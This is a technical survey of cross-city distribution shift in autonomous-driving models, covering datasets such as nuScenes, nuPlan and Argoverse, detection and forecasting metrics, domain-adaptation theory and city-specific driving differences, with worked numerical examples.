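# Cross-city distribution shift in driving perception and trajectory prediction models

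## Datasets, tasks and scores used to test a driving model in a new city

Cross-city distribution shift is the change in a driving model's input data when the model is used in a different city from the one where its training data was recorded. Streets, vehicles, road markings and driving habits differ between cities, and a model trained in one city usually makes larger errors in another. This affects every kind of learned model in a self-driving car, from those that detect vehicles in sensor data to those that choose the car's path.

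*UniTraj* (Feng, Bahari and colleagues, 2024) reports a typical test, in which a model trained in a source city, Boston, is run on recordings from a target city, Singapore. The model, AutoBot, predicts where nearby vehicles will be over the next six seconds. After training on 10,000 Boston samples, its average error, measured roughly in meters, was 2.2 in Boston and 3.4 in Singapore. AutoBot trained on 10,000 Singapore samples had an error of only 2.1 in Singapore, so the increase is not simply because Singapore traffic is harder to predict. A change of equipment is also an unlikely cause, because the recordings come from nuPlan, a dataset collected with the same model of minivan in every city (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, *Towards learning-based planning*, 2024).

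### From sensor data to a driving plan

Most self-driving systems divide the work into stages, and most transfer experiments test one stage at a time. The first stage uses cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses and returns a three-dimensional point cloud.

A 3D detector takes lidar points, camera images or both, and returns a list of boxes around vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, each with a class and a confidence score. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) defines each box with seven numbers: three for its center, three for its length, width and height, and one for its heading. Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road, building or bicycle, to every pixel in a camera image.

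Online mapping means drawing the local road map from live sensor data, without a map made beforehand. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) distinguishes two forms of output. Some models produce a top-down grid in which each cell is labelled as empty, lane marking or road edge. Others produce lines with coordinates for lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings. Camera images contain no direct depth information, so the difficult step is working out where on the ground the things in the image are.

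Motion forecasting usually starts from tracks instead of raw images. The model takes the recent positions, speeds and headings of road users, together with a lane map, and predicts several possible future paths for one of them, each with a probability. It predicts several because a car approaching a junction may turn or go straight on. Wilson, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Argoverse 2*, note that forecasting data is self-labelled, since the rest of the recording shows where everyone went. Detection data from a new city must first be labelled with boxes, either by people or by software.

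The planner, which comes last, combines the map, the surrounding traffic and the forecasts into a path for the car itself. The path is a series of positions and headings that a controller turns into motion. Testers can compare it with a recorded human drive (open-loop testing) or let the planner steer in simulation, where its actions affect the situations it faces next (closed-loop testing).

Testing the stages separately makes causes easier to find, but it doesn't show how errors in one stage affect the next. If the detector misses a car, that car has no track, so the forecaster cannot predict its path. The nuPlan tracks come from a slow, accurate offline system that uses both past and future frames, and a moving car has no access to future frames. AutoBot's drop in performance in Singapore therefore doesn't include any further drop that a live detector's errors would have caused there.

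### The datasets

Nearly all research on transfer between cities uses a small group of public datasets. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) and *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) describe two of the most used.

| Dataset | Cities | Sensors | Size | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Karlsruhe | Stereo cameras, 1 lidar | 22 scenes, 1.5 hours | Caesar and colleagues |
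| Cityscapes | 50, mostly in Germany | Stereo camera | 5,000 finely and 20,000 coarsely labeled images | Cordts and colleagues |
| nuScenes | Boston, Singapore | 6 cameras, 1 lidar, 5 radars | 1,000 scenes of 20 s, 1.4 million boxes | Caesar and colleagues |
| Argoverse 1 | Pittsburgh, Miami | 9 cameras, 2 lidars | 113 labeled scenes; 324,000 forecasting scenarios of 5 s | Sun and colleagues; Wilson and colleagues |
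| Argoverse 2 | Austin, Detroit, Miami, Palo Alto, Pittsburgh, Washington, D.C. | 9 cameras, 2 lidars | 1,000 labeled scenes of 15 s; 250,000 forecasting scenarios of 11 s | Wilson and colleagues |
| Waymo Open | San Francisco, Phoenix, Mountain View | 5 cameras, 5 lidars | 1,150 scenes of 20 s, 12 million lidar boxes | Sun and colleagues |
| Lyft | Palo Alto | Cameras, lidar | 366 scenes, 2.5 hours; 1,118 hours of forecasting data | Caesar and colleagues; Wilson and colleagues |
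| nuPlan | Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh, Singapore | Cameras, lidars | 1,282 hours of tracks, 128 hours with sensor data | Karnchanachari and colleagues |

The number of hours in a driving dataset is a poor measure of its variety. Lyft's 1,118 hours of forecasting data come from a single 10 km stretch of road, whereas the 763 hours in Argoverse 2 cover 2,220 km. For transfer research, it matters more whether a dataset includes several cities recorded in the same way. For nuScenes, two Renault Zoe cars with identical sensor layouts drove in Boston and Singapore, so the equipment is the same in both cities. KITTI covers only Karlsruhe, so any test that moves a model between KITTI and another city also changes the lidar, the cameras and the labeling rules.

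Whether a test score measures performance in new cities also depends on the dataset's official split into training and test data. Cityscapes keeps each city entirely within one part of the split, so its standard test score measures performance in unseen cities, though mostly German ones. According to *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, more than 80% of the validation and test samples in nuScenes lie within five meters of a training sample, so its standard score reflects performance on familiar streets.

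Datasets from 2025 and 2026 cover many more places than earlier ones. NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-Autonomous-Vehicles collection has 306,152 clips of 20 seconds, about 1,700 hours, from 25 countries and, according to *ReDrive* (2026), more than 2,500 cities. *ScenePilot-4K* (Wang, 2026) has 3,847 hours of front-view video from 1,210 cities in 63 countries and regions, with both left-hand and right-hand traffic. CROWD (Alam, Bazilinska and Bazilinskyy, 2026), a collection of dashcam segments from YouTube, has the widest coverage, with 36,204 hours from 10,538 places in 238 countries and territories. Its ready-made splits keep all data from a given locality in the same split.

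These broad datasets have weaker labels. Alam and colleagues generated CROWD's object boxes with an existing detector, YOLOv11x, and warn users not to treat them as validated truth. Software also estimated the 3D boxes in NVIDIA's *PhysicalAI Autonomous Vehicles NCore*, a subset of about 1,100 clips. A new detector's score against such boxes measures agreement with another model, which may be weaker in some countries than in others. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (Schwarzkopf, Immel and colleagues, 2026) presents KITScenes Multimodal, which offers more detail but less breadth. It was recorded in European cities with irregular street layouts, using lidar that reaches beyond 400 m, and includes very detailed maps and a benchmark for online mapping.

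### Scores for detection and segmentation

Intersection over union, or IoU, measures how well a predicted region fits the true one. It is the area or volume that the two share, divided by the area or volume that they cover together:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{intersection}}{\text{union}}$$

If a car's true outline from above is 4 m by 2 m and the predicted box is the same size but half a meter too far forward, the two share 7 m² and together cover 9 m², so the IoU is 7/9, or 0.78. If the box is a full meter too far forward, the IoU falls to 6/10, or 0.60.

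Average precision, or AP, turns these overlaps into a score for a whole test set. A detection counts as correct if its IoU with a true object reaches a set threshold. For vehicles KITTI and Waymo Open both use 0.7, so the first box in the example passes and the second fails. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects that the detector has found. Lowering the confidence threshold admits more detections, which raises recall and usually costs precision. AP is the area under the resulting curve. With $p(r)$ for the precision at recall $r$, Sun and colleagues define it as

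$$\text{AP} = 100 \int_0^1 \max\{p(r') : r' \ge r\}\, dr$$

Suppose a test set contains four cars and a detector returns four boxes. Ranked by confidence, the first, second and fourth boxes are right and the third is wrong. Precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.5, and after the fourth box it is 0.75 at a recall of 0.75. The detector misses one car, so recall stops there. AP is then 100 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75), or about 69. mAP is the mean of AP over several classes.

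The nuScenes benchmark matches boxes by the distance between their centers on the ground and averages AP over thresholds of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. Caesar and colleagues chose this rule to separate detection from errors in an object's size and orientation. A box placed a meter too far forward does not match at IoU 0.7 but does at a 2 m threshold, so the difference between a nuScenes AP and a KITTI AP does not measure the effect of the city.

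For segmentation, IoU counts pixels. Cordts and colleagues give the formula for one class as

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of pixels correctly given that class, $FP$ the number wrongly given it and $FN$ the number that belong to it but received another label. The counts run over the whole test set. The mean over the classes, 19 of them in Cityscapes, is mIoU. Imagine 1,000 pixels, of which 940 are road and 60 are bicycle, and a model that confuses 20 pixels in each direction. Road scores 920/960, or 0.96, and bicycle scores 40/80, or 0.50. The mIoU is 0.73 even though 96% of the pixels are right. A rare class weighs as much as a common one, and a new city can pull mIoU down a long way through a few small classes.

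### Scores for forecasting

A forecaster returns $K$ paths, usually six, and the standard scores judge only the best of them. Let $\hat y_t^k$ be the position on path $k$ at time step $t$, $y_t$ the true position and $T$ the last step. The minimum average and final displacement errors are

$$\text{minADE} = \min_k \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat y_t^k - y_t \rVert, \qquad \text{minFDE} = \min_k \lVert \hat y_T^k - y_T \rVert$$

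The miss rate is the share of cases in which no path ends within 2 m of the true end point. None of these scores takes the probabilities into account. The brier-minFDE does, by adding a penalty when the model gave a low probability $p$ to the path that ended closest:

$$\text{brier-minFDE} = \text{minFDE} + (1 - p)^2$$

For example, a model might predict two paths over three time steps. The first, with probability 0.7, is off by 0.2, 0.6 and 1.6 m. The second, with probability 0.3, is off by 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 m. The second path ends closer to the true end point, so minFDE is 1.4 m and the case is not a miss. The brier-minFDE is 1.4 + (1 − 0.3)², or 1.89. The minADE depends on how the best path is chosen. The formula above gives 0.8 m, from the first path. The Argoverse benchmark defines the best path as the one with the smallest end-point error, as *Learning to Predict Vehicle Trajectories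 with Model-based Planning* (2021) points out, which gives 1.2 m.

All four scores remain in use; *HiMAP* (2026) reports them on Argoverse 2. The AutoBot errors from Boston and Singapore are brier-minFDE values. The probability penalty in this score is at most 1, so at least 0.3 m of the 1.3 difference between the two models in Singapore must come from error in position.

### The city-by-city matrix

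The standard experiment trains one model per city and tests every model in every city. The results form a matrix with training cities as rows and test cities as columns. The AP values below are invented examples for an easy city A and a hard city B.

| Trained in | Tested in A | Tested in B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 50 |
| B | 70 | 60 |

Across the rows, the model from A loses 30 points when tested in the other city, while the model from B gains 10. These changes partly reflect how hard each city is, so they don't show that training in B produces a model that transfers better. City B may have denser traffic or more hidden vehicles, and even the model trained there scores only 60. Comparing scores within a column holds the test set fixed. In both cities, the model from the other city scores 10 points less than the local one.

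Running a model in the target city without any adaptation is zero-shot transfer. The score there of the same kind of model trained on local data is the in-city reference. The transfer gap is the difference between them on the same target test set:

$$\text{transfer gap} = \text{in-city reference} - \text{zero-shot score}$$

For error measures, where lower is better, the subtraction is reversed, so the Boston forecaster's gap in Singapore is 3.4 − 2.1 = 1.3. The drop along a row is the transfer gap plus the difference between the two cities' in-city references, which for the model from A is 10 + 20 = 30.

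Real data can be misleading in the same way. Sun and colleagues trained lidar detectors on scenes from San Francisco and on a similar number of scenes from a suburban group, Phoenix and Mountain View. They scored vehicle detection by average precision (AP), weighted by how accurately the detector estimates heading.

| Trained in | Tested in San Francisco | Tested in suburbs |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 49.2 | 36.7 |
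| Suburbs | 42.5 | 44.0 |

Comparing along the rows, the San Francisco detector's score drops by 12.5 and the suburban detector's by only 1.5, which suggests that the San Francisco detector transfers much worse. Comparing down the columns, the transfer gaps are nearly equal, at 7.3 and 6.7.

The gap between a local model and one from another city is a reliable measure of transfer only if the local model is strong. For pedestrians in the suburbs, the local detector scored 20.6 and the one from San Francisco 19.9. The local detector was weak, probably because the suburban training data held only 210,000 pedestrian boxes, against 2.0 million in San Francisco. A detector trained on both datasets scored 25.7. Feng and colleagues avoided the most obvious form of this problem by drawing the same number of samples from each city.

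### Adapting a model to the target city

Methods for shrinking the gap differ mainly in what data they may use from the target city. Unsupervised domain adaptation uses labeled data from the source city and unlabeled recordings from the target city to adjust the model before deployment. Domain generalization uses no target data. It trains a model, often on several source cities, to work in places it has no data from. Test-time adaptation updates the model during deployment with the data that arrives as the car drives. This suits trajectory prediction because the true path is known a few seconds after each prediction.

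Gap closed is the share of the transfer gap that a method recovers:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{adapted score} - \text{zero-shot score}}{\text{in-city reference} - \text{zero-shot score}}$$

If adaptation raises the score of the model from A in the invented matrix from 50 to 56 in city B, it closes 6 of the 10 points in the gap, or 60%. The ratio makes methods easier to compare across cities of different difficulty, but it becomes meaningless when the gap is tiny. For the suburban pedestrians, the gap is 0.7 points, and by this formula the detector trained on both areas closes more than 800% of it.

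## Kinds of distribution shift and what learning theory guarantees

A transfer gap shows how much accuracy a model loses in a new city, but not what kind of change caused the loss. Unlabeled recordings from the target city are enough to correct for some kinds of change, but others require labeled examples from that city or somewhere like it.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let $x$ stand for a model's input, such as a camera image, and $y$ for the correct output. Each city has its own joint distribution of the two, $p_S(x,y)$ for the source and $p_T(x,y)$ for the target. A joint distribution factors in two ways:

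$$p(x,y) = p(y \mid x)\,p(x) = p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$$

Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, classify shifts by which of these factors changes.

In covariate shift, only the input distribution changes, so $p_S(x) \neq p_T(x)$ while $p_S(y \mid x) = p_T(y \mid x)$. For example, building fronts in the target city may have tiles or shutters that never appear in the source images, but the right label for those pixels is still "building".

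Label shift is a change in how common each class is, so $p_S(y) \neq p_T(y)$ while $p_S(x \mid y) = p_T(x \mid y)$. For example, the target city may have ten times as many scooters, but they look the same as those in the source city. Some driving research uses the term differently. *An Empirical Study on Knowledge Transfer under Domain and Label Shifts* (2026), a lidar benchmark, uses it for a change in the list of classes, such as when one dataset splits a class that another keeps whole.

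Concept shift means that the same input requires a different output, so $p_S(y \mid x) \neq p_T(y \mid x)$. For example, a car on the right-hand half of a two-way street should stay there in Boston, but in Singapore that position puts it in the path of oncoming traffic. Moreno-Torres and colleagues consider concept shift the hardest of the three, and they define it narrowly as a change in $p(y \mid x)$ with $p(x)$ unchanged. In 2012 they regarded problems where both distributions change as "impossible to solve". A move between cities usually changes both to some degree, but *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) dealt mainly with covariate shift and left the other kinds to future work.

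Whether a difference between cities is a concept shift or a covariate shift can depend on what the input contains. If a planner receives only the car's position across the road, driving side is a concept shift. If it also receives the lane directions, the input shows which side applies, so the correct maneuver for a given input is the same in every city. Driving side is then a covariate shift, but the source data contains no inputs like those in the target data.

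### Correcting for a change in class shares

Label shift can be corrected exactly. Suppose scooters are 2% of the objects in the source city, and a classifier trained there gives some object a probability of 0.30 of being a scooter. The odds of a scooter were 2 to 98 before the classifier processed the image and 30 to 70 afterwards, so the image multiplied the odds by 21. In a city where scooters are 20% of objects, the odds start at 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 21 gives odds of 5.25, or a probability of 0.84.

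Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved the general rule. With $p$ for the original probability, $b$ for the old share and $b'$ for the new one, it can take the form

$$p' = \frac{p\,\frac{b'}{b}}{p\,\frac{b'}{b} + (1-p)\,\frac{1-b'}{1-b}} = \frac{3}{3 + 0.571} = 0.84$$

With a cut-off of 0.5, the object's label changes from "other" to "scooter" although the image is the same.

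The correction assumes that nothing has changed within either class. If scooters in the target city carry large delivery boxes, or if many more of the other objects are bicycles, the factor of 21 is wrong. The correction also assumes that about 30% of the source objects given the original probability of 0.30 are scooters.

Developers can estimate the new share without labeling anything in the target city. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) does this using the classifier's known error rates in the source. If the classifier labels 80% of scooters and 1% of other objects as scooters, and it labels 16.8% of all objects in the target city as scooters, then the true share $q$ must satisfy $0.80q + 0.01(1-q) = 0.168$, so $q$ is 0.20. The method needs source examples of every class that occurs in the target, and a classifier whose outputs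 differ between the classes.

An older method guesses each class's share of the new data, uses the guess to correct every prediction, averages the corrected probabilities to get a better guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) found that temperature scaling, a common way to make a classifier's probabilities more accurate, leaves the average prediction, which this method relies on, systematically biased.

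### Reweighting, and why driving side defeats it

Covariate shift has a similar remedy. If narrow streets make up 5% of the source images and 50% of the target images, training can give each narrow-street image ten times its normal weight. In general the weight is

$$w(x) = \frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}$$

*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) explains that the weighted source error then estimates the target error without target labels. The estimate becomes unstable when a few source images carry most of the weight. If the source has no images of some situation in the target, $p_S(x)$ is zero there and the weight is undefined.

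Driving side is an example of this. Boston recordings contain practically no cars driving normally on the left side of the road, and more driving in Boston will not add any. Johansson and colleagues constructed a small example where two rules both fit the source data perfectly, but one is right and the other wrong on every target case. Unlabeled target data didn't help choose between them. Something similar can happen with oncoming cars. In Boston they are to the left of the recording car and beyond the center line, so a model could identify them correctly by either fact. In Singapore they are still beyond the center line, but on the right. The labeled Boston data gives no reason to prefer the center-line rule, which still works in Singapore.

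Mirroring recordings left to right supplies part of what is missing. Flipping a Boston recording, along with its lane map and tracks, produces traffic that drives on the left and crosses the oncoming lane to turn right. If half the training data is flipped, the rule "oncoming cars are on the left" is wrong half the time, so training should favor the center-line rule.

Mirroring Boston recordings fills in much of the road geometry missing for Singapore, but other differences remain. The writing on the signs is now backwards, and the signs are not the ones used in Singapore. Boston drivers may turn right on red after stopping unless a sign forbids it, whereas Singapore allows the mirrored turn, left on red, only where a sign permits it. A planner trained on mirrored recordings could therefore learn a maneuver that is illegal at most Singapore junctions. The recordings also retain Boston drivers'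 habits, such as how large a gap they accept before merging. Addressing the remaining concept shift requires evidence from a place that drives on the left.

### The Ben-David bound

When the source doesn't cover the target, theory can still put an upper limit on the target error. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known limit, for problems with two classes. Leaving out a correction for sample size, it is

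$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + \lambda$$

Here $h$ is the trained model, $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of models that training could have produced, and $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ are the model's error rates in the source and the target.

The divergence $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ measures how much the rate at which two models disagree can differ between the two cities. It is twice the largest such difference over all pairs of models in $\mathcal{H}$. It requires no labels, and Ben-David and colleagues approximate it by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If that classifier is wrong on a share $e$ of a balanced sample, the estimated divergence is $2(1-2e)$. Random guessing gives zero, while an error rate of 10% gives 1.6, half of which is added to the bound on target error. For a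 model with a 5% source error, the bound is then at least 85%, even if the model's actual target error is 10%. When the cities' images are easy to tell apart, the bound is too loose to certify a model.

The joint error $\lambda$ is the smallest total error, source plus target, that any single model in $\mathcal{H}$ could achieve:

$$\lambda = \min_{h' \in \mathcal{H}} \left[\varepsilon_S(h') + \varepsilon_T(h')\right]$$

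If the lowest combined error that any single model in the set can achieve on the source and target cities is large, no model in the set suits both cities, and training on the source alone cannot be expected to produce a good target model. Calculating this error requires target labels, so it is unknown in unsupervised adaptation.

The proof compares the trained model with the best joint model. If both are mostly right in the source, they rarely disagree there. The divergence limits how much more often they can disagree in the target. If it is small, they rarely disagree in the target either, and since the best joint model is mostly right there, the trained model must be too.

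### Why matching features can fail

The bound inspired a family of methods that align features, the internal numbers a network computes from its input, so that those from the two cities look alike. Alignment shrinks the divergence, but it can't reduce the joint error and may increase it, because a model restricted to the aligned features can compute fewer functions of the input.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example with a single number as input. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −0.5. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 1.5. The rule "label 1 between −0.5 and 1.5" is right for both, so the joint error is zero. Adding 1 to the source inputs and subtracting 1 from the target inputs aligns them, so that both fill the range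 from 0 to 1 evenly and the divergence is zero. But the label is now 1 above 0.5 in the source and below 0.5 in the target, so the same input needs opposite labels in the two domains. The joint error rises from 0 to 1, and a model with no source error gets every target case wrong. Alignment that removed all evidence of driving side from Boston and Singapore images could likewise prevent a planner from being right in both cities.

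A difference in class shares also limits alignment. If the features have the same distribution in both cities, a classifier that uses them must label the same share of objects as scooters in each. If scooters actually make up 2% of objects in one city and 20% in the other, the classifier's error rates in the two cities add up to at least 18%. Zhao and colleagues proved a more general limit of this kind, and *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls alignment combined with low source error "fundamentally flawed" when class shares differ. In practice alignment is usually only partial, so these results show how it can fail but don't prove that it always will.

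Domain generalization methods have no target data. *Rural Readiness* (2026) notes that no method can always guarantee a useful error rate on an unrestricted target. It aims instead to compete with the classifiers that keep their error below a chosen level in every source domain. This goal is relative, so meeting it gives no protection if all of those classifiers fail in the new city.

### Whether accuracy at home predicts accuracy elsewhere

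Experiments from around 2020 were more encouraging than the theory. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models on familiar and shifted data, including satellite images and wildlife photographs. Models that scored higher on familiar data also scored higher on shifted data, in a nearly linear relation that held across architectures and training set sizes. Scores can still drop a lot under such a relation. If three models scored 70, 80 and 90 on familiar data and 40, 50 and 60 on shifted data, the relation would be perfectly linear, but each model would lose 30 points.

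Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a similar pattern in how often two neural networks give the same answer. Measuring agreement needs no labels, so it can be used to estimate accuracy in a new place from unlabeled recordings.

Miller and colleagues themselves found a weaker relation between accuracy on the training distribution and accuracy elsewhere for tissue scans from different hospitals. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) found cases on the same scans where higher accuracy on the training hospitals went with lower accuracy on others. One cause is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) showed that shortcuts make the relation nonlinear and make agreement between models a less reliable guide to accuracy. In *Accuracy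 on the wrong line* (2024), a color shortcut combined with wrong training labels reversed the slope, though stopping training early prevented this.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) challenge the reassuring reading more directly in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They searched test sets for groups of examples where the relation reverses. For chest X-rays from an unfamiliar hospital system, the correlation across models was 0.86 on the full test set but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 of the 71,433 images. Random subsets kept the positive relation, and the final check used models that had not been used to choose the examples. The reversed groups varied a lot in size. In PACS, a set of object images in four visual styles, the largest clearly reversed group had only 250 of 3,929 images.

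These are mostly classification results, so the figures may not hold for driving. They still show why a single score for a target city is not enough, because a forecaster could improve on Singapore as a whole while getting worse at turns across oncoming traffic.

### Whether special training methods beat ordinary training

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a common test with seven image datasets and nine algorithms. Carefully implemented ordinary training, which minimizes average error on the pooled source data, matched or beat the specialized methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also insisted that each method include a rule for choosing its final settings. Tuning on target labels would use information that a developer entering a new city doesn't have.

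*WILDS* (2020) moved testing to naturally occurring shifts, such as new hospitals and camera locations. It includes datasets on which models trained in the ordinary way lost a lot of accuracy, and leaves out real shifts that caused little loss. The benchmark is therefore good for testing remedies, but it can't show how often a change of place causes a large loss of accuracy.

Ordinary training and methods designed for domain generalization no longer perform equally well on every benchmark. On PACS, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 83.8% for ordinary training. Two older methods, IRM and CORAL, score 81.1% and 83.5%, while several newer ones score between 85% and 87%. GMoE has the best average, 87.3%, but scores 76.7% on sketches, slightly below ordinary training's 77.1%.

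The older result may also have depended on the benchmarks used. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most popular benchmarks don't contain the shifts that make shortcuts harmful, which would explain why ordinary training does so well on them. Similarly, moving a model from Boston to Pittsburgh wouldn't reveal whether it relies on driving-side shortcuts, because oncoming cars are on the left in both cities. In Singapore they are on the right, so a method that offers no benefit between the two American cities might still be useful there.

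Large pretrained models make it harder to tell whether a test domain is really unseen. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) points out that web-scale training data covers many of the domains that older tests treated as unseen. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) finds the standard benchmarks too easy for CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, possibly because its training data included similar images. If a driving model is built on a pretrained model of this kind, some of its accuracy in Singapore may come from web photographs of the city, even if its driving data includes no recordings from there.

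## What differs between cities, and how to separate it from differences between datasets

Two cities usually differ in several ways at once, so a transfer gap can result from a combination of covariate, label and concept shift. The table lists the main differences, the kind of shift each mostly causes, and the tasks each is likely to affect most.

| Difference | Main kind of shift | Tasks that should suffer most |
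|---|---|---|
| Vehicle sizes | Label shift, if box size counts as part of the label | Lidar detection |
| Mix of road users | Label shift | Detection and segmentation of rare classes |
| Street appearance | Covariate shift | Camera segmentation |
| Road geometry and lane layout | Covariate shift | Online mapping, planning |
| Driving side | Covariate shift if the input includes lane directions, otherwise concept shift | Forecasting, planning |
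| Traffic rules | Concept shift, unless the input includes the rule | Planning |
| Traffic density and speed | Covariate shift | Forecasting, planning |
| Driving habits | Concept shift | Forecasting |
| Weather and light | Covariate shift | Camera detection and segmentation |

### Vehicles, streets and weather

Vehicle size counts as label shift because the mix of sizes changes between cities, while a car of a given size returns much the same lidar points in any country. The laser usually reaches only the one or two sides of a car that face it, so the detector estimates the rest of the box from the sizes in its training data. Where long cars are more common, the best estimate for the same few points is a longer box. *MDT3D* (2023), a study of training on several lidar datasets, cites earlier work that found object size to be a predominant cause of lost accuracy between regions. A vehicle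 type absent from the source city is a different problem because the detector has no examples of its shape.

Building materials, plants and road paint change a camera image much more than they change a lidar point cloud. Caesar and colleagues compared three detectors' scores on the Singapore part of the nuScenes validation set with their scores on the whole set. Mean AP was 6% and 8% lower in Singapore for the two camera detectors, and 1% lower for the lidar detector. All three had trained on data from both Singapore and Boston, so these drops don't measure transfer to an unseen city. Because the whole set includes the Singapore scenes, the comparison also understates the difference between the two cities.

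The same detectors lost far more at night, when the two camera models dropped by 55% and 58% and the lidar model by 36%. A lidar supplies its own light, so darkness alone probably doesn't explain its drop. The night scenes may also contain different objects or come from different streets. Rain mattered much less, with changes ranging from a 10% drop to a 3% gain. If one city's recordings include more night driving than another's, the difference in light could easily affect the results more than the difference in streets.

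Road layout affects planners directly. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to imitate human drivers in 3,200 scenarios from Boston, then had it drive in simulated Singapore traffic. The policy failed to reach its goal in 57.7% of cases. It failed and left the road in 36.0% of cases, and failed and hit another vehicle in only 3.9%. In one example, two vehicles drifted off a Singapore road that was narrower than the Boston roads used in training. However, a policy trained in Singapore also failed in 44.5% of cases, so the change of city doesn't explain most of these failures.

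Traffic density also varies between cities. Wang and colleagues fitted a distribution of vehicles per kilometer of lane to the nuPlan recordings from each city, with means of 0.85 in Pittsburgh, 0.81 in Boston and 0.45 in Singapore. These values are low, probably because a recording car's sensors cover only part of each map section, so the ratios between cities are more informative than the values themselves. Denser traffic makes detection harder because more vehicles are hidden behind others, and it makes forecasting harder because each driver reacts to more neighbors.

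### Driving habits measured in nuPlan

In *Planning with Adaptive World Models for Autonomous Driving*, Vasudevan, Peri and colleagues (2024) compared driving behavior in the four nuPlan cities, starting with the distance between the recording car and the vehicle ahead. The distributions differed a lot between cities. The average distance was shorter in Boston than in Pittsburgh, which they took as a sign of more aggressive driving in Boston.

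The following car is the recording vehicle, so these distances partly reflect how the project's drivers drive, as well as local habits. Cars also stand close together in slow queues, so a congested city can have short distances even if its drivers are cautious.

Vasudevan and colleagues then fitted a standard car-following model, the Intelligent Driver Model, to each city's recordings. When two cars travel at the same speed $v$, the model's desired gap between them is

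$$s = s_0 + vT$$

where $s_0$ is the minimum gap at a standstill and $T$ is the headway, the extra gap in seconds of travel. The fitting procedure tried combinations of settings and kept the one whose simulated vehicles stayed closest to the recorded positions. The table shows the results in the model's usual units, with the desired gap at 5 m/s (18 km/h) calculated from them.

| City | Minimum gap (m) | Headway (s) | Maximum acceleration (m/s²) | Maximum deceleration (m/s²) | Gap at 5 m/s (m) |
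|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Boston | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 8.5 |
| Singapore | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| Las Vegas | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

Vasudevan and colleagues interpret Boston's smaller minimum gap as tailgating, which is consistent with the measured distances. But Boston's fitted headway is three times Pittsburgh's, so above 1 m/s the simulated Boston drivers leave more room than Pittsburgh's. Las Vegas is also ambiguous, because its simulated drivers follow closely but brake so gently that Vasudevan and colleagues call them the least aggressive by acceleration and braking. The fitted values are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests a coarse search, and quite different combinations may fit the recordings about equally well. The table is therefore better evidence that traffic moves differently in the four cities than of how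 much any one driving habit differs.

Driving habits also vary within cities. When Vasudevan and colleagues fitted the model to each recording separately and grouped the results, their planner worked best with 16 groups, far more than the number of cities. Many of the groups included recordings from several cities. The planner used the previous two seconds of traffic to choose a group for each situation. Leaving a city out of the training data for this step lowered the planner's closed-loop score there by only 0.04 to 0.40 points out of 100. The rest of the planner follows fixed rules and isn't trained, so a fully learned planner might lose more.

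This suggests that some of the concept shift from habits becomes covariate shift once a model can observe how nearby drivers behave. A driver who has followed the car ahead closely for the past two seconds will probably keep doing so in any city. Other habits, such as whether a driver will yield at the next junction, can't be observed in so short a history.

### How datasets confound the comparison

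Most results described as tests in a new city compare two datasets from different companies. The city changes, but so does almost everything else about the data. KITTI and Waymo Open are a common pair. Eskandar, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of the Generalization Ability of Lidar 3D Object Detectors*, class a move between them as a change of location. It is also a change of equipment and labels:

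- The country changes from Germany to the United States, and the typical vehicle becomes larger.
- Both main lidars have 64 beams, but KITTI's cover a vertical angle of 26.8° and Waymo's 20.0°. The beams in KITTI are on average about a third further apart, so fewer of them hit a car at the same distance. Waymo's cars also carry four more lidars.
- KITTI has labels only for objects in the frontal view, and its list has eight classes where Waymo's has four.
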